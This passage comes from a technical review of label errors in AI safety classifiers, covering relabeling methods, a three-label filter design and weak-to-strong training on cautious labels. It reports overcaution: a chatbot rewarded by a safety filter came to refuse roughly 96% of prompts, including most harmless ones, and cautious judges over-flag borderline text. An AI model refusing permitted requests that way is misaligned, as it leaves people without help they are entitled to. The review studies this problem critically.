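Zhu and colleagues checked the method on the toxicity dataset by having people relabel 2,000 comments, half of which the method had marked as mislabeled. People found 604 wrong labels, 415 of them among the marked comments. The researchers therefore report that the method detects 68.7% of errors.

That figure depends on the sample, in which half the comments were marked, compared with only 4.8% of the dataset. People also found errors in 189 of the 1,000 unmarked comments. At that rate, about 18% of all comments have wrong labels that the method missed. Another 2% have wrong labels that it marked, so it detects only about a tenth of the errors. Some of the 18% may reflect different definitions of toxicity, because the dataset counts a comment as toxic when as few as 30% of voters call it toxic.

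The other problem is that most of the proposed changes were wrong. Of the 1,000 marked comments, the method changed 903 from non-toxic to toxic, and people agreed with 342 of those changes (38%). It changed 97 from toxic to non-toxic, and people agreed with 73 (75%). If the people were right, for every 1,000 changes the method added 561 false alarms and removed 73, while it removed 342 missed harms and added 24. The new labels would then contain more errors overall than the old ones and lean further towards "unsafe".

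Classifiers trained on the changed labels nevertheless scored better. In the most independent test, on the 2,000 comments that people had checked, the F1 score of a BERT classifier rose from 47.3% to 53.9%, and that of a GPT-2 classifier from 41.3% to 55.2%. F1 does not count harmless comments that a classifier correctly passes, so it can rise even when false alarms increase. For example, on the 1,000 marked comments, the new labels match people's judgements less often than the old ones (41.5% against 58.5%) but have a higher F1 (54% against 10%).

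For the conversation datasets, the researchers measured accuracy on examples whose labels the method had not changed. BERT's accuracy rose by about a percentage point or less on three of the four datasets, and from 48.0% to 63.2% on Anthropic Harmless. This test excludes the examples whose labels the method changed, which are the most likely to be borderline. None of the tests measured false alarms on borderline text separately.

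The changes towards "safe" were right often enough to be useful, though 97 examples is a small sample. A developer trying to reduce over-flagging could make only those changes, or send them to reviewers first. Removing suspect examples is safer than changing their labels, because removing a correctly labelled example adds no new error. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) removed examples flagged by a different detector, which raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.6 points on average. On two sets of photographs, at least 90% of the examples it removed had wrong labels, compared with 41.5% of the toxicity labels that Zhu and colleagues changed, so success on photographs is a poor guide to how well a detector will work on harm labels.

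### A third label for disputed texts

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes filters with a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harm depends on context or about which reasonable policies differ. Operators can move the boundary between safe and unsafe by treating these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The Qwen team started with 1.19 million examples. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled ones, and the team used a small hand-labelled set as a reference for combining the votes. To find controversial cases, the team split the data into two halves and trained two models on the first half, one with extra "safe" examples and one with extra "unsafe" examples. Both models then labelled the second half, and any text they labelled differently was marked controversial. The team swapped the halves and repeated the process, and later used a larger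 model to clean the labels again.

(The report says that adding safe examples makes a model more permissive, but then describes the model with extra safe examples as the strict one. One of these must be a slip. It makes no difference to the method, which needs only the disagreements.)

Changing the mix of training examples moves a model's cut-off. A model trained with every "unsafe" example counted twice will ideally flag texts with a noisy posterior above one third, while one trained with every "safe" example counted twice will flag those above two thirds. Texts between the two cut-offs are the controversial ones. The Qwen team tuned its ratios on a validation set, so its actual cut-offs probably differ.

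This helps with over-flagging only where the labels are inconsistent. In the two-group example, safe borderline prompts have a noisy posterior of 0.65, which would put them just inside the controversial band, so they would pass in loose mode. If the labeler flagged 75% of them, both models would classify them as unsafe, and so would the finished filter in either mode.

The report compares versions of the four-billion-parameter filter with and without the third label, before the final cleaning. The table gives F1 scores on prompts, with averages calculated from those scores.

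| Benchmark | Two labels | Three labels, strict | Three labels, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Loose mode gains about 10 points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which have permissive labels, and loses about 11 on Aegis, which has strict ones. Neither mode beats the two-label filter on average, so the benefit comes from choosing the right mode for each policy.

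The report's headline averages use whichever mode, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark. On prompts, this gives the largest filter an average of 90.0. With one mode throughout, it would average 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the best rival's 87.0. The lead on replies holds even with strict mode alone, which averages 83.6 against the best rival's 79.9.

A developer can choose between the modes with few gold labels, because the modes differ only on the controversial texts. By checking 100 of these at random, reviewers can estimate the share that is truly unsafe to within about 10 percentage points. If false alarms and missed harms matter equally, loose mode is better when fewer than half of the controversial texts are unsafe. These reviews would cover the texts where disputes are most common, but they would miss safe texts that the filter confidently labels unsafe.

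The report has little evidence about safe text that resembles harmful text. On replies to XSTest, which uses such prompts, the four-billion-parameter filter scored 93.7 with two labels. With three, it scored 91.6 in strict mode and 93.7 in loose mode, so the third label did not improve the score there.

The Qwen team also used the filter to train a chatbot, and this experiment did measure refusals. The chatbot earned a reward only if the filter labelled both its reasoning and its reply safe, with "controversial" counted as unsafe. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6% without visible reasoning, and from 6.5% to 95.2% with it. The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. If the 96.6% rate covers all of them, the chatbot refused at least 64% of the harmless ones. A second reward, which also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, brought the rate down to 5.3%. The first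 reward would have produced a similar rise even with perfect harm labels, because a refusal is nearly always safe.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a filter with a more adjustable boundary between safe and unsafe. Operators can set their own threshold on its confidence score and change its policy while it is in use. The developers relabelled training examples from many public datasets and removed some whose label had switched between safe and unsafe, about 10% of the data. This makes the labels more consistent, but it may remove the borderline examples most needed to train a filter.

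### Other recent attempts

Two recent papers still use forward correction, though neither is about harm labels. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) trains a model through T and then blends its predictions with the recorded labels. *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) applies the same idea to a language model's choice of each next word.

There is some direct evidence that classifiers learn over-flagging from their labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained hate-speech classifiers on labels from language models that over-flagged comments about border control. The classifiers produced four to five times as many false alarms on that topic as its share of the test set would predict, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. The evidence is thin because only about 11 test comments concerned the topic. Removing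 those comments changed the overall F1 score by at most 0.004, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the problem.

A correction that learns from machine-made labels cannot be expected to do better than those labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) adjusted the verdicts of safety classifiers after training, using reference labels that agreed with human ones 92% to 93% of the time. Agreement with people generally moved towards that level, rising in four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset and falling in the other two.

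Human checks can make such a correction more trustworthy. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that an automated judge was labelling long, evasive answers as refusals, and introduced a screen for these mistakes. Human reviewers agreed that 123 of the 138 labels it flagged as likely errors were wrong, and disputed none of the 345 it marked as correct. The screen flagged 36.5% of 218,901 recorded refusals from 26 models as likely errors.

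Correcting the refusal labels lowered the paper's average estimate of how much safety training suppresses cultural knowledge only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, but for one model the estimate fell from 20.5 to 1.9. Applying the average correction to every model would have corrected that one far too little. The labels were for refusals, not harm, and the researchers corrected an evaluation without retraining anything.

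People can also review likely errors instead of estimating flip rates. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a validator picked out a language model's doubtful toxicity labels for people to review. People then verified 5,000 conversations that the validator had not picked, and found four toxic ones among the 4,800 labelled non-toxic. The paper calls this a false-negative rate of 0.083%, but it is the share of "non-toxic" labels that are wrong. The miss rate β, which is the share of toxic conversations labelled non-toxic, could be much higher if toxic conversations are rare.

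Relabeling flagged prompts as safe without human review is riskier. According to *aiXamine* (2025), the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench rechecks prompts that a panel of language models has judged unsafe. It sends each one to a small Mistral model and includes the prompt as safe if the panel judges the reply safe. But a harmful request can get a harmless reply, such as a refusal. *DDOR* (2026) found that the benchmark's hard subset includes a request for ways to make illicit funds look legitimate. A model that refuses this prompt would appear to over-refuse.

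Researchers have mostly tried to reduce over-refusal by adding examples or changing training, without correcting the flip rates. *FalseReject* (2025) provides about 15,000 training prompts that look harmful but are not, with suitable replies, and another 1,100 human-annotated test prompts. It reports fewer unnecessary refusals after training on the first set. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* trains a model to represent harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes more differently. Both approaches target borderline text, but neither paper tests whether correcting α would have worked as well or reduced the number of new examples needed.

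*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of safety judges used to reward chatbots in training, counts borderline cases separately. Annotators labelled 200 replies, some from a band in which the main judge was uncertain. In that band, GPT-4o-mini flagged 58.1% of the harmless replies and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 25.8%. The first figure is close to the 65% in the two-group example. A correction could use either judge's rate as a separate α for borderline replies. The band contained only nine harmful replies, of which GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight, so its β there is very uncertain.

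## Weak-to-strong experiments: many weak labels against a few verified ones

A strong model trained on a weak labeler's output sometimes becomes more accurate than the labeler, without any correction to the loss. If this also worked for over-flagging, a developer could buy many cheap, cautious labels and train a strong model on them without correcting the false alarms. Weak-to-strong experiments test how far such a model can improve on its labels, and some measure how many gold labels would produce an equally accurate model. Few use harm labels, and none appears to use a labeler chosen because it leans towards "unsafe".

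### The set-up

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained three models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family for each task. They fine-tuned a small model on gold labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on these weak labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on gold labels to find the highest score it could reach. They mainly measured how much of the gap between the weak labeler's score and this ceiling the student recovered. If the labeler scores 70%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

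On 22 two-class language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the labeler was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer, which was the task closest to judging harm.

The measure uses overall accuracy, so it can rise while over-flagging gets worse. Suppose α and β are both 20% for a weak labeler and both 5% for a gold-trained model. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, a student with an α of 22% and a β of 2% would recover 53% of the accuracy gap, even though it flags more safe text than its labeler.

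### Which errors students copy

Burns and colleagues compared the effects of systematic and random label errors in a small experiment on SciQ, a set of science questions. The weak labelers were simple classifiers that used only some of a language model's internal features. The student used all of them, so it could reproduce a labeler's mistakes, and it scored little better than the labeler. The researchers then randomly flipped gold labels until these were as inaccurate as the weak labels. A student trained on the flipped set was far more accurate than its labels.

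A third test added random flips to one weak labeler's output. The student recovered roughly that labeler's original accuracy, which suggests that it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

The two versions of the running example differ in the same way. With enough data, a student can average out false alarms that are spread evenly over safe prompts. If the false alarms cluster on borderline prompts, a student with more weak labels only learns more reliably to call those prompts unsafe.

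Burns and colleagues also kept the error rate fixed on ordinary language tasks and changed which labels were wrong. Students learned the errors much faster when the wrong labels belonged to the longest texts than when the errors were a weak model's own. In an extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak label to each text, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Students then recovered almost none of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

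If a judge reacts to alarming verbs, those verbs are a similar clue to its errors, though a less obvious one than length. These errors may also be easier for a student to copy because they all lean towards "unsafe". The errors in the length test affected both classes, so the student had to learn the right answer and reverse it for long texts. To copy the cautious judge, it only has to treat alarming verbs as another sign of harm.

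More encouragingly, larger students agreed with their labelers' errors less often than smaller ones did, perhaps because pretrained models have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller models. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at imitating human errors. Caution about certain words is common among people, so it may be one of the easier errors to imitate.

The most successful remedy in these experiments was a loss that encourages the student to keep its own predictions when they contradict the weak labels. The training target blends the weak label with the student's prediction, after that prediction is rounded to 0 or 1. With the weakest labeler and the largest student, the loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

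The rounding cut-off could reintroduce over-flagging. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch counts as positive, because their classes were balanced. For unbalanced data, they suggest calculating the positive share from the weak labels. In the running example, 35.6% of prompts have a weak "unsafe" label but only 20% are unsafe, so rounding would give at least 1,560 safe prompts an "unsafe" target. A developer who knows α and β could use the corrected share of 20% instead.

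Gold labels can also help after a model has been trained on weak ones. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a student on weak labels, froze it, and used gold labels to train a linear classifier on its internal features. The classifier averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original model and 82% for full fine-tuning on gold labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the true classes easier to separate. A student trained on cautious labels might likewise represent harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes differently, even while flagging both. The comparison does not vary the number of gold labels, so it does not show whether a few hundred would be enough.

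### What a gold label is worth

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between gold and weak labels. Their main weak labeler was a Qwen-1.5 model with half a billion parameters, and their student was Llama-3 8B. The tasks were two-class language tasks, most about choosing correct answers to questions. They priced a gold label at one notional dollar and a weak label at 50 cents, 10 cents or 1 cent.

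The student trained first on the weak labels and then on a separate set of gold ones. Each stage ended when the student's ranking of held-out examples stopped improving, and the held-out labels counted towards the budget.

When weak labels cost 10 cents each, buying only weak labels did best on average over five tasks for budgets up to $64. A mixture of weak and gold labels did best at $256 and $512, and buying only gold labels did best from $1,024.

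The next table gives averages over three tasks for a version that also used Burns and colleagues' confidence loss in the weak stage. Leaving that loss out changed accuracy by at most two points at the two higher prices. Each cell shows the best accuracy within the budget (guessing would score 50%) and the share of purchased labels that were weak.

| Budget | Weak labels at $0.50 | Weak labels at $0.10 | Weak labels at $0.01 |
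|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 50% (none weak) | 59% (all weak) | 69% (all weak) |
| $65 | 54% (90% weak) | 69% (all weak) | 75% (all weak) |
| $257 | 61% (90% weak) | 76% (90% weak) | 76% (90% weak) |
| $1,025 | 81% (none weak) | 82% (90% weak) | 82% (90% weak) |
| $4,097 | 86% (none weak) | 86% (none weak) | 86% (none weak) |

Weak labels helped most when gold labels were scarce. A $257 budget gave at most 61% when spent entirely on gold labels, and 76% with a mixture in which weak labels cost 10 cents each. If the whole budget was spent, that mixture contained roughly 135 gold labels and 1,200 weak ones. With about 1,000 gold labels, weak labels added only about a point, which was less than the variation between runs. With about 4,000, the best plan used no weak labels, even when they cost a cent each. Weak labels therefore stopped helping between 1,000 and 4,000 gold labels, probably near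 1,000.

At budgets of $257 and above, cutting the price of a weak label from 10 cents to 1 cent didn't raise accuracy, apparently because the student had already learned most of what it could from these labels.

The gold labels in these experiments were used to teach the student a task, which is different from correcting a lean. If the 135 gold labels in the mixture came from a random sample of the running example's prompts, they would be enough to estimate its α to within about 8 percentage points. For safe borderline prompts alone, the margin would be about 18 points. Mallen and Belrose used their gold labels only for direct training, so they did not test whether using them to estimate flip rates would have worked better.

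They tested two ways to get more from the same budget. Adding two labelled examples to each prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points, and it hardly mattered whether those examples had weak or gold labels. The other method used the gold labels for the examples where the student's predictions were least certain after the weak stage. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%.

If harm labels are chosen for review because the student is uncertain about them, reviewers would rarely see false alarms about which the student was confident. The method of Gligorić and colleagues has the same weakness. This selection method also always picks the most uncertain examples, so other prompts have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot turn the resulting gold set into an estimate of the overall α.

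Larger students needed fewer gold labels. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 1,024 gold labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but 256 elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, reached 92% with ten gold labels, the fewest its fine-tuning service accepted, so weak labels did not help at any budget. Mallen and Belrose caution that this model's earlier training may have made MMLU unusually easy for it.

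A developer's harm policy may be less familiar to a model than general knowledge, especially where the policy separates safe from unsafe in an unusual way. Mallen and Belrose also did not test the very high accuracies that a safety filter may need. They suggest that gold labels could matter more at those accuracies, to settle edge cases, or less, if the model already represents the task clearly.

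### The gold labels behind the weak ones

The prices don't include the cost of making the weak labeler. Mallen and Belrose trained it on 8,000 gold labels, which would cost $8,000 at their own price, nearly twice their largest budget. Weak labels stopped being worth buying at about 1,000 gold labels, so a developer who had to pay for all 8,000 would do better to train the student on them directly.

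The price is fairer if a suitable labeler already exists, as it often does for harm labels. But a ready-made safety filter may follow a different policy, whereas this weak labeler was trained on correct answers for each task. The pool of weak labels also included the labeler's own labels for its 8,000 training examples. These were probably more accurate than its labels for new text, so including them may make weak labels look slightly better than they are.

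More importantly, the weak labeler made mistakes because it was a small model. Its pool of examples was balanced, so there was no reason for its errors to favor one class. A cautious harm judge may be as capable as the student and still over-flag because it is instructed to. The budgets in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many gold labels would outweigh such a judge's labels.

### Studies on harmlessness and toxicity

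Two small studies use tasks closer to harm labeling. The first, *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024), used GPT-2 small (roughly 120 million parameters) to supervise GPT-2 medium (roughly 350 million) in telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. The labeler scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the model trained on gold labels 0.863, so the student recovered 18% of the gap between the labeler and the gold-trained model.

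Combining several weak labelers by vote raised the student's score only to 0.754. The pilot study reports this as a significant improvement, but the share of the gap recovered fell slightly, to 17%, because the labelers improved too.

The study does not report false alarms and missed harms separately. Its dataset has 6,421 unsafe prompts and 5,047 safe ones. If the score is plain accuracy and the test set has the same mix, a score of 0.750 could mean that the student flags 57% of safe prompts and misses no harm, or that it misses 45% of unsafe prompts and raises no false alarms. The study's example shows a missed harm, but one example is little evidence of how common each type of error is.

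The safe prompts also make over-flagging hard to detect. ChatGPT wrote them in response to a request for "safe and useful prompts", which is unlikely to produce many that resemble harmful requests.

The study's toxicity test measured generated text instead of labels. The researchers trained GPT-1 and GPT-2 models to continue sentences and scored the results with Perspective API, an automated toxicity rater. The average score was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. The study reports that the student recovered 37% of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling, but its formula gives 63%; the published figure is the share that remained. A lower toxicity score does not show whether the student also avoided harmless topics.

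*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of chatbot replies to the same prompt, with one reply preferred as less harmful. The experiments covered four sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of the openly available Pythia family (70 million to 1 billion parameters). They used 4,000 pairs to train models on gold labels, 4,000 for weak labels and 4,000 for testing. After training on gold labels, the smallest models scored 90.95% (GPT-2) and 92.45% (Pythia).

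Better labelers produced better students. Longer training made students more like their labelers, and after enough passes over the data, the largest GPT-2 student scored below the smallest GPT-2 model that had supervised it. Yao and colleagues also prove that a student's accuracy and calibration can differ from its labeler's only as far as the two models' predictions differ, so a student that closely copies its labeler will have similar calibration.

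That is a larger problem with cautious labels than it was in their experiments. Their two smallest models had calibration errors of 0.042 and 0.049, so the models' confidence was off by 4 to 5 percentage points on average. A student that exactly learned the noisy posterior of the running example would have a calibration error of 0.164, almost all of it from overestimating the danger of safe prompts.

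The design cannot detect a general lean towards "unsafe". The model gives each reply a score, and its prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair. If caution lowered every reply's score by the same amount, the differences would not change, and neither would the accuracy. A wrong answer means that the model ranked the pair in the wrong order, so it cannot be classed as a false alarm or a missed harm.

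### More weak labels, or better chosen ones

Later work gives little reason to think that more weak labels alone will overcome a lean. In a synthetic experiment, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) trained students on 75, 2,000 and 20,000 weak labels. With 75, the student fitted its training labels perfectly but scored about the same as its labeler on new data. With 2,000, it overtook the labeler. With 20,000, it overtook the labeler early in training but then got worse. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a particular statistical model, that training on weak labels does not converge to the truth. Mixing them with the strong model's original data generally does not help either, because both sources are biased.

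*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that differences in knowledge between student and labeler could explain how a student that scores 60% ends up at 75% after learning from a labeler that scores 70%. By that reasoning, a student would have little basis for correcting a judge if both had learned the same caution from similar safety data. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that pretraining gives a student a starting point from which it can overcome a labeler's systematic bias. Pretraining may help less if the student also learned the bias during it.

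Other researchers try to use only the weak labels that are likely to be right. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns from a model's internal activations which labels to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the strong model's answers to questions it can probably answer correctly, and smooths the weak labels for the rest. Neither estimates the flip rates α and β, and no weak-to-strong study appears to have combined such estimates with a small gold set.

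In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that simply removing wrong labels can leave students weak on hard mathematics problems. Removing doubtful harm labels could similarly leave them weak on borderline prompts. Shi and colleagues also improved the remaining questions and labels, and on some models their students recovered the whole gap.

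*SafeSteer* (2026) shows that a student need not inherit its teacher's over-refusal. The teacher was a model steered so strongly towards safety that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student trained from it did not over-refuse on them. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a general benchmark, so the result gives little evidence about harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The method also transfers the teacher's behaviour selectively, unlike ordinary training on a cautious labeler's verdicts.

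### What balanced tests and small models leave untested

Burns et al. and Mallen and Belrose both tested their students on equal numbers of examples from each class. On such a test, the labeler in the running example scores 89%, and so does a labeler with the rates reversed (an α of 2% and a β of 20%). In 10,000 requests of which 100 are harmful, the first would flag 1,980 harmless requests and miss 2 harmful ones, while the second would flag 198 and miss 20. Balanced tests could still reveal a lean if researchers reported the two error rates separately, which would take no extra work.

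Balancing noisy training data causes another problem, because it changes the flip rates. Burns and colleagues dropped examples from the larger class using the true classes, but a developer with only noisy labels would have to balance the recorded labels. In the running example, that means keeping all 3,560 prompts labelled "unsafe" and only 3,560 of the 6,440 labelled "safe". The dropped prompts are nearly all truly safe and correctly labelled, so α rises from 20% to 31%. For the safe borderline prompts in the two-group version, it rises from 65% to 77%. A developer who estimated the flip rates before balancing would then correct with values of α that were too low.

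The harm studies also used very small models by current standards. If larger students copy fewer errors, as Burns and colleagues found, these studies may overstate how many a modern student would copy. But a modern student can also detect subtler patterns in what a judge over-flags, which could make a consistent lean towards "unsafe" easier to learn. An experiment could test this by training small and large students on the same over-flagged labels and counting their false alarms on safe borderline prompts.
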